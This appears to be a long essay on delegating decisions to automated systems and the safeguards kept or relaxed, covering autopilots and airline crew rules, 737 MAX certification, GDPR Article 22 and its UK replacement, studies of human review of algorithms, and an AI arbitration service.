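The autopilot moves the controls to hold a course and altitude, while a separate system adjusts the engines' thrust. Before departure, the pilots enter a list of points with altitudes and speeds into a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and directs it from one point to the next. The autopilot can also land the plane at airports with the right equipment.

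The pilots still choose where the plane should go. They decide whether to take off, how to avoid a storm and which airport to use if a passenger has a heart attack. Delegation to an autopilot is therefore narrower than delegation to an arbitrator or a credit score, and the pilots can end it at any moment. American certification rules require that each pilot can quickly disconnect the autopilot, and that the pilots get a distinct warning whenever it disengages.

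### The responsible pilot

Under U.S. regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to", the operation of the aircraft. The international rules of the air make the commander responsible whether or not he is handling the controls. Neither makes an exception for the autopilot. *Brouse v. United States* (1949) arose from a collision between a small private plane and an army fighter under "robot control". A federal judge held that the people in charge of a plane under robot control still had to keep "a proper and constant lookout".

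Holding the pilot responsible for everything has had few opponents, partly because it places very little burden on manufacturers and airlines. It can even help them, since the pilot is an obvious person to blame when the equipment fails. This responsibility protects passengers only if the pilot has the information, skill and time to change what happens.

### From three crew members to two

Large airliners of the 1950s carried a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems. From 1948, American rules required one on planes above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and airlines began flying smaller jets such as the DC-9 with two pilots. By 1981 Boeing was developing the larger 757 and 767, which automated much of the engineer's work. The main American pilots' union objected and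 threatened a national stoppage.

The Reagan administration appointed a three-member task force, whose findings the union agreed to accept. In July 1981 the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new planes safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. Two-pilot jets had been in service for about fifteen years by then, and the task force found no sign that they were less safe than three-crew jets. In this case, the evidence of reliability came before the safeguard was relaxed.

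Later accident rates support the decision. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying had fallen worldwide from about one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Two-pilot crews became almost universal during that time. Engines, collision warnings and training also improved, so the figures can't show that removing the engineer made flying safer. The two-pilot Boeing 747-400 has also had far fewer fatal accidents per flight than the older three-crew 747s, but that comparison has the same problem. Still, such a large improvement would be hard to explain if the third crew member had been essential.

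The FAA relaxed a crew requirement on much weaker evidence in 1984, when it began letting some Cessna business jets fly with one pilot instead of two. According to its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), the agency reasoned at the time that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and that the exemption would produce useful data. Forty years later, a review found incomplete records, training on the wrong equipment and falsified pilot checks. The FAA also found that when flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessnas also flown by one pilot. In September 2026 it announced that it would end the exemptions.

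The FAA's accident comparison has two weaknesses: it uses rates per aircraft, not per hour flown, and it compares the jets with other models instead of the same models flown by two pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* that two industry groups have asked for the underlying data. The falsified checks are a stronger reason for the decision, because the FAA had allowed single-pilot flight only for people with the required training.

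### One pilot awake

Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Some long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. European rules require two pilots on passenger jets, although one may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. Under the proposal, a pilot could be alone for two hours or more.

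The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as current practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They found several problems:

- In an earlier simulation, a pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice a colleague's incapacitation. The available sensors were slower and less accurate, particularly if he was only partly incapacitated.
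- A pilot may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In the simulator, most crews had difficulty following a rule that kept the newly awake pilot out of decisions.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. One pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.
- The lone pilot can't leave his seat, even to go to the toilet.

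Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not prove that leaving a lone pilot at the controls is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to help that pilot, and in one experiment sleepiness after waking had no measurable effect on how crews handled an interrupted rest.

In January 2025, before the final report appeared, Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that the agency had postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA now intends to work on better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show that the technology improves safety. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) adds a task on alerting systems for the crews of large planes, but none of its 12 new rulemaking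 tasks concerns smaller crews.

EASA puts the burden of proof on the companies that want to remove the second pilot. The U.S. Supreme Court did the reverse in *Mitsubishi*, when it trusted arbitrators with antitrust claims before anyone had tested them on such claims.

Pilots' organizations oppose the change altogether. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues that automation can make two pilots safer but can't replace one of them, and a global federation of transport unions has joined the campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Pilots have jobs to protect, but the European study supports their main safety arguments, at least for current cockpits.

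### Can pilots still take over?

The duty to take over depends on pilots being able to fly without the automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this ability in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from U.S. airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing in a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation. About every two minutes, a researcher asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight.

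The 16 pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls, although only two said they ever practiced with the main automatic aids switched off. They had much more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, only one finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should give up the landing and climb away, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart.

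The researchers also introduced instrument failures and secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. In one test, every airspeed display was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 let the plane slow until it triggered the warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of them triggered the warning four or more times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session tended to make more navigation errors and to have more trouble with the false airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but the study had few participants and no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation. The test was also harder than a real flight, because the copilot was told not to point out mistakes. The results therefore show what one pilot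 can do alone, which is another reason to keep two pilots.

Hand-flying skills may also fade more easily than the American results suggest. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing without the usual guidance. They found that the pilots' level of practice and training made a significant difference.

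False airspeed readings had already contributed to a major accident. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognized the stall. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

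The French accident investigation bureau found that neither copilot had been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The captain had left the cockpit to rest shortly before the emergency and returned about a minute and a half after it began. The flight met the legal requirement for qualified pilots at the controls, but their training had not prepared them for this emergency.

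Automation weakened one safeguard, pilots' ability to fly by hand, by removing the daily practice it depended on. Regulators at first responded with advice, and in 2013 the FAA and EASA both encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Later that year the FAA adopted a binding rule that required simulator training in stalls, unreliable airspeed and manual flying by 2019. But in 2016 the U.S. Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA didn't know how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate process for assessing their ability to do so. The FAA issued fuller guidance in 2022.

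### How manufacturers came to certify their own designs

Pilots can't inspect an autopilot's software before each flight, so they rely on the regulator to have checked it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design, then an airworthiness certificate for each plane built to it. Checking every detail of a modern airliner would take more engineers than the FAA employs, and manufacturers often know more about their designs than the FAA does. The law has therefore long let the agency appoint manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

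Under the older system, the FAA chose these people individually and they reported to its engineers. In 2005 it created a program in which an approved company runs its own certification unit and selects the members. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". But Boeing pays the unit's members and loses money when they delay a plane. In October 2018, shortly before the first crash of a 737 MAX, Congress went further and directed the FAA to fully delegate the tasks it had approved such units to perform.

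### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. The software ran when the autopilot was off and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading led the software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation.

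A House of Representatives committee investigated for eighteen months and blamed Boeing and the FAA. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't understand the change. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and Boeing recognized that such a delay could be catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

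Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing was therefore relying on pilots to correct a failure in software most of them had never heard of. The pilots' legal responsibility had not changed, but Boeing had used it to justify a less cautious design.

### What Congress restored

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept the delegation but added conditions. The FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a manufacturer's unit, and company managers who interfere with those people face penalties. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will respond before letting the company certify a critical feature. Manufacturers must also give the agency information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.

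Another provision required newly certified airliners to have modern systems for alerting the crew to faults, with a deadline of December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two MAX versions by then, and Congress exempted them from the deadline, two years after it had enacted the provision. In return, it required additional safety features on every MAX, including those already in service.

The FAA approved the MAX 7, the smaller of the two versions, on August 3, 2026. The agency reports that its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot behavior and crew alerts, and required changes to the flight-control software and the engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) notes that the new legal requirements had greatly lengthened the process. *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing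 way for deliveries* (Holloway, 2026) reports that approval of the larger MAX 10 followed in October.

Pressure to certify aircraft faster has returned. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Transportation Secretary complained about long approval times and foreign competition. Some delays may well be unnecessary, but speed and competition were also among the pressures on Boeing when it designed the MAX.

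### What Boeing has got back

After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes. It withdrew the same power for the 787 in 2022 because of manufacturing problems. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for both models in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power for all new planes of both models. Airways points out that this power covers finished aircraft and doesn't let Boeing approve either model's design.

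The FAA based the full return on eight months in which its inspectors and Boeing's had reported similar production quality. Few authorities in the earlier cases made such a comparison before relaxing a safeguard. The FAA's comparison was imperfect, because Boeing knew the FAA was watching and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had failed to refit its bolts. The FAA had been issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate since 2019, so a government inspector had approved the plane without catching the mistake. This supports the agency's argument that its inspectors can do more good by watching assembly than by repeating the last check. The FAA capped MAX production after the accident and has since raised the limit from 38 planes a month to 47, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says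 Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

The FAA's administrator told Reuters that the aim was "not to soften our regulatory compliance requirements" but to work more collaboratively with Boeing (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years in 2025, so the agency will have to decide by mid-2028 whether to renew it again.

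### Why aviation kept more of its safeguards

An airliner crash is impossible to hide, whereas a false shortfall in a post office's accounts can look like theft for years. A crash also leads to an investigation by people who neither built the plane nor approved it, and subpostmasters had no equivalent. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. It can't change the rules itself, but it publishes its findings and its recommendations to the FAA.

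Pilots are also better placed to defend a safeguard than borrowers or credit card customers. They have unions and expert knowledge, and they are on the plane when something goes wrong. In 1981 their threat to stop work led to a public examination of the evidence, although they lost the argument.

International rules make it harder for one country to relax its standards alone. Airlines need permission to fly to other countries, and manufacturers need foreign regulators to accept their planes. After the second MAX crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, made its own assessment before letting the plane fly again in Europe.

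Cost also matters. An airline can spread the cost of a second pilot over hundreds of passengers, while having a person review every small credit application might cost a lender more than it earns from the loans.

These protections work best for safeguards that outsiders can see. A union can count the pilots in a cockpit, and foreign regulators can read a crew rule. They were much less likely to notice that Boeing employees had withheld a test result from the FAA, or that an experienced captain could no longer navigate without a computer.

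## European limits on fully automated decisions

Under European law, a computer should not make the most serious decisions about people on its own. France enacted the first version of this rule in 1978. The European Union (EU) extended it to all member states in Article 15 of a 1995 Directive, then replaced that article in 2016 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

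| Text | Decisions it covers | When a computer may decide alone | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Judgments of someone's behavior based on an automated profile | Never | To know and challenge the data and the reasoning |
| Directive, 1995 | Significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal traits | For a contract, or under a law with safeguards | To know the logic involved, and usually to give a point of view |
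| GDPR, 2016 | Significant decisions based solely on any automated processing | If necessary for a contract, under a law with safeguards, or with explicit consent | A human, a hearing, a challenge, and meaningful information about the logic |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | As in the GDPR | As in the GDPR, but a contract is enough even if a human could decide | As in the GDPR |
| UK Act, 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Generally, with limits for sensitive data | Information about the decision, a hearing, a human and a challenge |

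Since 1978 the ban has shrunk, while the rights of people whom a computer has judged have mostly grown.

### A ban that few people used

The French law was strictest with judges. If a decision involved assessing someone's behavior, a court could not base it even partly on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

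The 1995 Directive required every member state to restrict automated decisions by officials and companies, with some exceptions. For example, a company could automate a decision about a contract if it gave the applicant what he had asked for or let him put his point of view. The Commission had warned in 1992 that a human decision-maker may give a computer's answer too much weight because it looks objective. Yet the Directive covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could argue that it didn't apply when a clerk signed whatever the computer produced.

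German judges accepted much of that argument. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if it merely gave a bank employee the basis for the final decision. In Britain, anyone who wanted to opt out of automated decisions in advance had to write to each organization. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, described Article 15 as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around.

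Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers more kinds of processing and gives people stronger rights. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Lawyers disagreed about whether the person could also demand an explanation. The preamble mentions one, but the binding articles require only "meaningful information about the logic involved".

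France relaxed its rule in 2018 by letting government agencies automate many individual decisions. The Constitutional Council accepted this on conditions, including that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The stricter rule for judges remains in French law almost fifty years after Parliament adopted it.

### The courts begin to enforce it

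In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed much of the gap that the German judges had left. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details and weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

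The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused nearly every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank but not from SCHUFA, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

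The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies. But the Court didn't define how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A bank that also looks at income and employment may say that the score is only one factor, and an outsider would need the bank's records to check this.

The Court settled much of the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. An explanation of that kind would tell her more than the list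 of reasons that American credit law requires for rejected borrowers. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Dutch judges have examined whether a human review was real. Four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of them, the court found Uber had not proved meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. It makes sense that the burden of proof fell on Uber, since the company held all the records.

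### The Commission's amendment

At present, a driver or borrower can argue that automation was not "necessary" for a contract because a human could have decided equally well. The Commission's amendment would remove that argument. A lender would still have to show that it needs to assess an applicant before lending, which is easy, but it would not have to show that a computer must make the assessment alone.

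Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the amendment to the Uber case. The study concluded that Uber could more easily defend automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers. That seems right, but drivers would keep their rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. Review by someone without the information or authority to change the outcome would still not satisfy those rights.

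The study also describes a related case in which six Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to learn how the company's systems affected their work. The Commission proposed letting organizations refuse requests that abuse this right for purposes other than data protection. A company might then refuse a request from a worker who was gathering evidence for an employment dispute.

The Commission presents the whole package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It didn't carry out a full impact assessment, so it has little evidence of what the change to Article 22 would save or whom it would harm.

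The amendment needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the Commission's restructuring of Article 22, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions. But it also describes a passage in the preamble under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. So the Council's drafters kept the form of the right but accepted much of the substance of the Commission's change.

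The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), included the modest limit that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. It also narrowed the proposed change to access requests, so that a company could refuse a request as abusive only by demonstrating that the requester had an "abusive intention". That would help workers, since wanting evidence for a lawsuit is not obviously abusive.

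The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions can start only when Parliament has its own position, White writes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament's position in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*. A split in the largest party group has since paused Parliament's negotiations, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. In December 2026, therefore, Article 22 still applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

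### The British replacement

The UK has gone further than the Commission proposes. Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026, generally let an organization automate a significant decision if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data. For example, a letting agency that uses software to reject prospective tenants can usually rely on its legitimate interest in finding reliable ones. Under the EU's rule, the agency would need a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorizes the decision, or the applicant's explicit consent.

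The agency has to tell the tenant about the decision and let him comment on it, have a person intervene, and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The agency can generally automate those only with the tenant's explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires the decision and there is a substantial public interest.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts into statute a test that regulators had already used. In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, says that reviewers have to check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and they should weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors.

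Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. The minister could use this power to stop companies from relying on token checks, or to declare a weak check sufficient. Parliament can only accept or reject such regulations as a whole. The British safeguard is therefore easier to change than it would be if changing the definition required a new Act.

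### Four seconds for each case

Both the EU and British rules depend on whether a human really takes part, which depends partly on how much time reviewers have for each decision. If a lender employs three people to review its software's recommendations for seven hours a day each, they have 1,260 minutes in total. With 200 applications a day, they can spend 6.3 minutes on each, enough to read a short file and perhaps notice a wrongly entered income. If the lender grows to 20,000 applications a day without hiring more reviewers, they have 3.8 seconds for each.

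The review has become nominal, although a trained person with full authority to overrule the software still approves every decision. The lender would need 300 reviewers to restore the original 6.3 minutes, which would cancel much of the saving from automation.

Extra time would not help a reviewer if the software gave them nothing useful to do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements by how much the human can affect the result. In the first, the person can only approve or block the machine's answer. In the second, they choose among answers at the end. In the third, they contribute repeatedly while the machine works. For example, a driver who can only accept or reject one route has much less influence than one who works out stops and road types with the route-planning software throughout.

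Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 22 treats human involvement too simply, because different forms of involvement fail in different ways. A person who can only press "stop" is particularly prone to fatigue, to trusting the machine too much, or to lacking the courage to interrupt it. They add that closer involvement makes the process easier to follow but makes responsibility for a mistake harder to assign. If the law ignores these differences, a reviewer may be blamed for a system that she had no real chance to correct.

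### What happens when people review algorithms

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from experimental evidence that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that such policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty systems. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

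Later experiments support much of his pessimism. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports on 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

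In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The participants risked nothing by choosing badly, but an employee who has to explain every disagreement with the AI to a manager may have even less reason to resist it.

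*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better. As systems improve, a human who reviews every case may therefore increasingly replace correct answers with wrong ones. But review has purposes besides average accuracy. A reviewer may also know something missing from the data, such as a borrower's explanation of a missed payment, and most of these experiments gave people no such advantage.

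Better design can make human review more effective. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interfaces that made people think before relying on AI advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these interfaces reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. These designs also take time that three reviewers with 20,000 files don't have.

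### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight part of a system's design. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, resist the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

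This duty fills a gap in Article 22 because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control, where a false match could be especially harmful.

Article 14 does not ban solely automated decisions. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the article to expert guidelines that treated oversight as one of several safeguards. Under those guidelines, more intensive testing could make up for less human supervision. They also ask how companies can meet the article's demanding requirements in systems they buy to make decisions without people. A developer can provide a stop button and a clear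 display, but the buyer decides how many cases each employee must handle.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports a proposal to move these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, lists the delay to the AI Act among the effects of the EU's deregulation drive. Companies can't easily follow unfinished standards, but the postponement lets them make these systems routine before the duty to build in oversight applies.

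### Would conditional permission protect people better?

The case for the British approach starts with the poor record of the ban on full automation. For more than twenty years, companies could avoid the ban by having an employee approve the computer's answer, and regulators rarely objected. The ban even rewards this token review, because a company that can point to a human reviewer escapes the rule. If the law allows automation openly, a company has less reason to pretend that a human made the decision, and the person affected gets a clear right to object.

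Conditional permission could also make better use of reviewers. Suppose the lender with 20,000 applications stops the four-second checks and has its three employees review only the decisions that applicants challenge. If 1 percent of applicants object, the employees have 200 cases a day and again have 6.3 minutes for each. Some applicants will also bring new information, and those are the cases where a human is most likely to improve on the software.

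This argument is persuasive for decisions that people can recognize as wrong, such as a refusal based on somebody else's debt. But the British approach still leaves some incentive for token review, because its rights apply only when there was no meaningful human involvement. The ban's record has also improved. Courts began to give Article 22 real force in 2023, with the SCHUFA and Uber rulings, only about two years before the Commission proposed its amendment.

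A right to challenge a decision also protects only people who learn of it, suspect a mistake and have the energy to object. The lender's 1 percent challenge rate, like a low overturn rate, doesn't prove that its software is accurate, since many rejected applicants may assume the computer was right. The Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so a regulator can act against an unlawful system even if no applicant complains.

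## AI arbitrators, prescribers and drivers

European law sets general rules for automated decisions, while American authorities have more often allowed AI to do one job at a time, under conditions written for that job. AI systems now draft arbitration awards, prescribe medicines and drive cars. In each case, a person at first had to check, approve or supervise the system's work. The cases differ in who may end that requirement and what evidence is needed first.

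### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organization that administers arbitrations, opened its AI arbitrator to the public on November 3, 2025. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) limited it to construction disputes between two parties who wanted a decision on written evidence, without a hearing. A case goes through five steps:

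1. The claimant pays $2,500, and both parties agree to use the system.
2. Each side files its arguments and evidence. The AI summarizes them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA replaces the arbitrator.
4. The AI analyzes the issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five business days after the parties' time for comments ends.

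Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and finalizes. But the association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* assures users that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions are accurate only if the human arbitrator really reconsiders the case.

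The parties would struggle to tell whether he did. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, they see the case summaries but not the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't compare the draft with the final award. They also agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses in any later lawsuit. The arbitrator reads the AI's answer before giving his own, much like the people in the hiring experiments who followed a biased AI's recommendations.

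The summaries are still an improvement, because in an ordinary arbitration a party may not learn that the arbitrator misunderstood its argument until it reads the award. For this reason, Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than a typical AAA arbitration.

### Consent and wider use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) strengthened its consent rule in February 2026. Under the first version of the rules, a case moved on to written submissions once the respondent had answered the claim or the deadline for answering had passed. The *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) also require the respondent to agree to the AI process before the case moves on. If the respondent refuses and the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes to the AAA's ordinary procedure.

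Companies can also agree to the AI arbitrator in a contract, before any dispute arises. The rules that apply are those in force when someone files the case, not when the parties signed the contract. Suppose two companies name the AI arbitrator in a 2026 contract and one files a case in 2030. If the AAA has reduced the human arbitrator's role by then, the new rules will govern their dispute. The AAA alone writes and interprets these rules, and it tells users that it may refine them as technology advances.

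The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has already extended its AI tool from construction disputes to commercial ones. When Quinn Emanuel described the tool in May 2026, it was for construction disputes and, as of March, had not issued its first award, partly because both sides had to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and decisions 20 to 25 percent faster. Quinn Emanuel's article gave the same figures, so they were probably first based on very few finished cases, if any. They also don't measure how often the AI's draft was right.

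According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA expects the tool to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent protects a builder who can refuse the AI process after a dispute begins. It would protect an employee much less if the employer made agreement to that process part of a standard contract, as thousands of employers did with ordinary arbitration after 1991.

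### Would the 1925 Act enforce an award made by AI alone?

A person signs every award that the AAA's system produces, but some start-ups already sell binding decisions by AI alone. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner will want a court to enforce the decision under the Federal Arbitration Act. The Act covers agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration" but does not define the word.

Horton argues that in 1925 the word "arbitration" meant a decision by a person. Law dictionaries of the time described arbitration as the submission of a dispute to chosen "persons", and distinguished persons from things. Under section 5 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a replacement arbitrator appointed by a court has the same power as if "he or they" had been named in the agreement. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar pronouns in the Patent Act when it held that an AI system can't be an inventor,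 though the Patent Act also used the word "individual". Section 10 of the Arbitration Act lets a court cancel an award if the arbitrator was partial or corrupt, and Horton thinks machines are incapable of either.

He accepts that the Act can cover things invented after 1925, just as an older law about "motor cars" covers a Volkswagen. In his view, the Act would cover AI too if its words were broad enough.

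David Evans, a Boston lawyer, reaches the same conclusion in Full Court Press's *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law* (2026). He points out that under section 7 witnesses "attend before" the arbitrators, a phrase that doesn't fit sending evidence to a computer program. His main argument concerns what he calls the "vacatur gap" (vacatur is the cancelling of an award). If an AI's training data leads it to favor contractors over homeowners, a homeowner harmed by that bias might still be unable to get the award cancelled, because courts look for partiality in an arbitrator's relationships, interests and attitudes, and a program has none of these.

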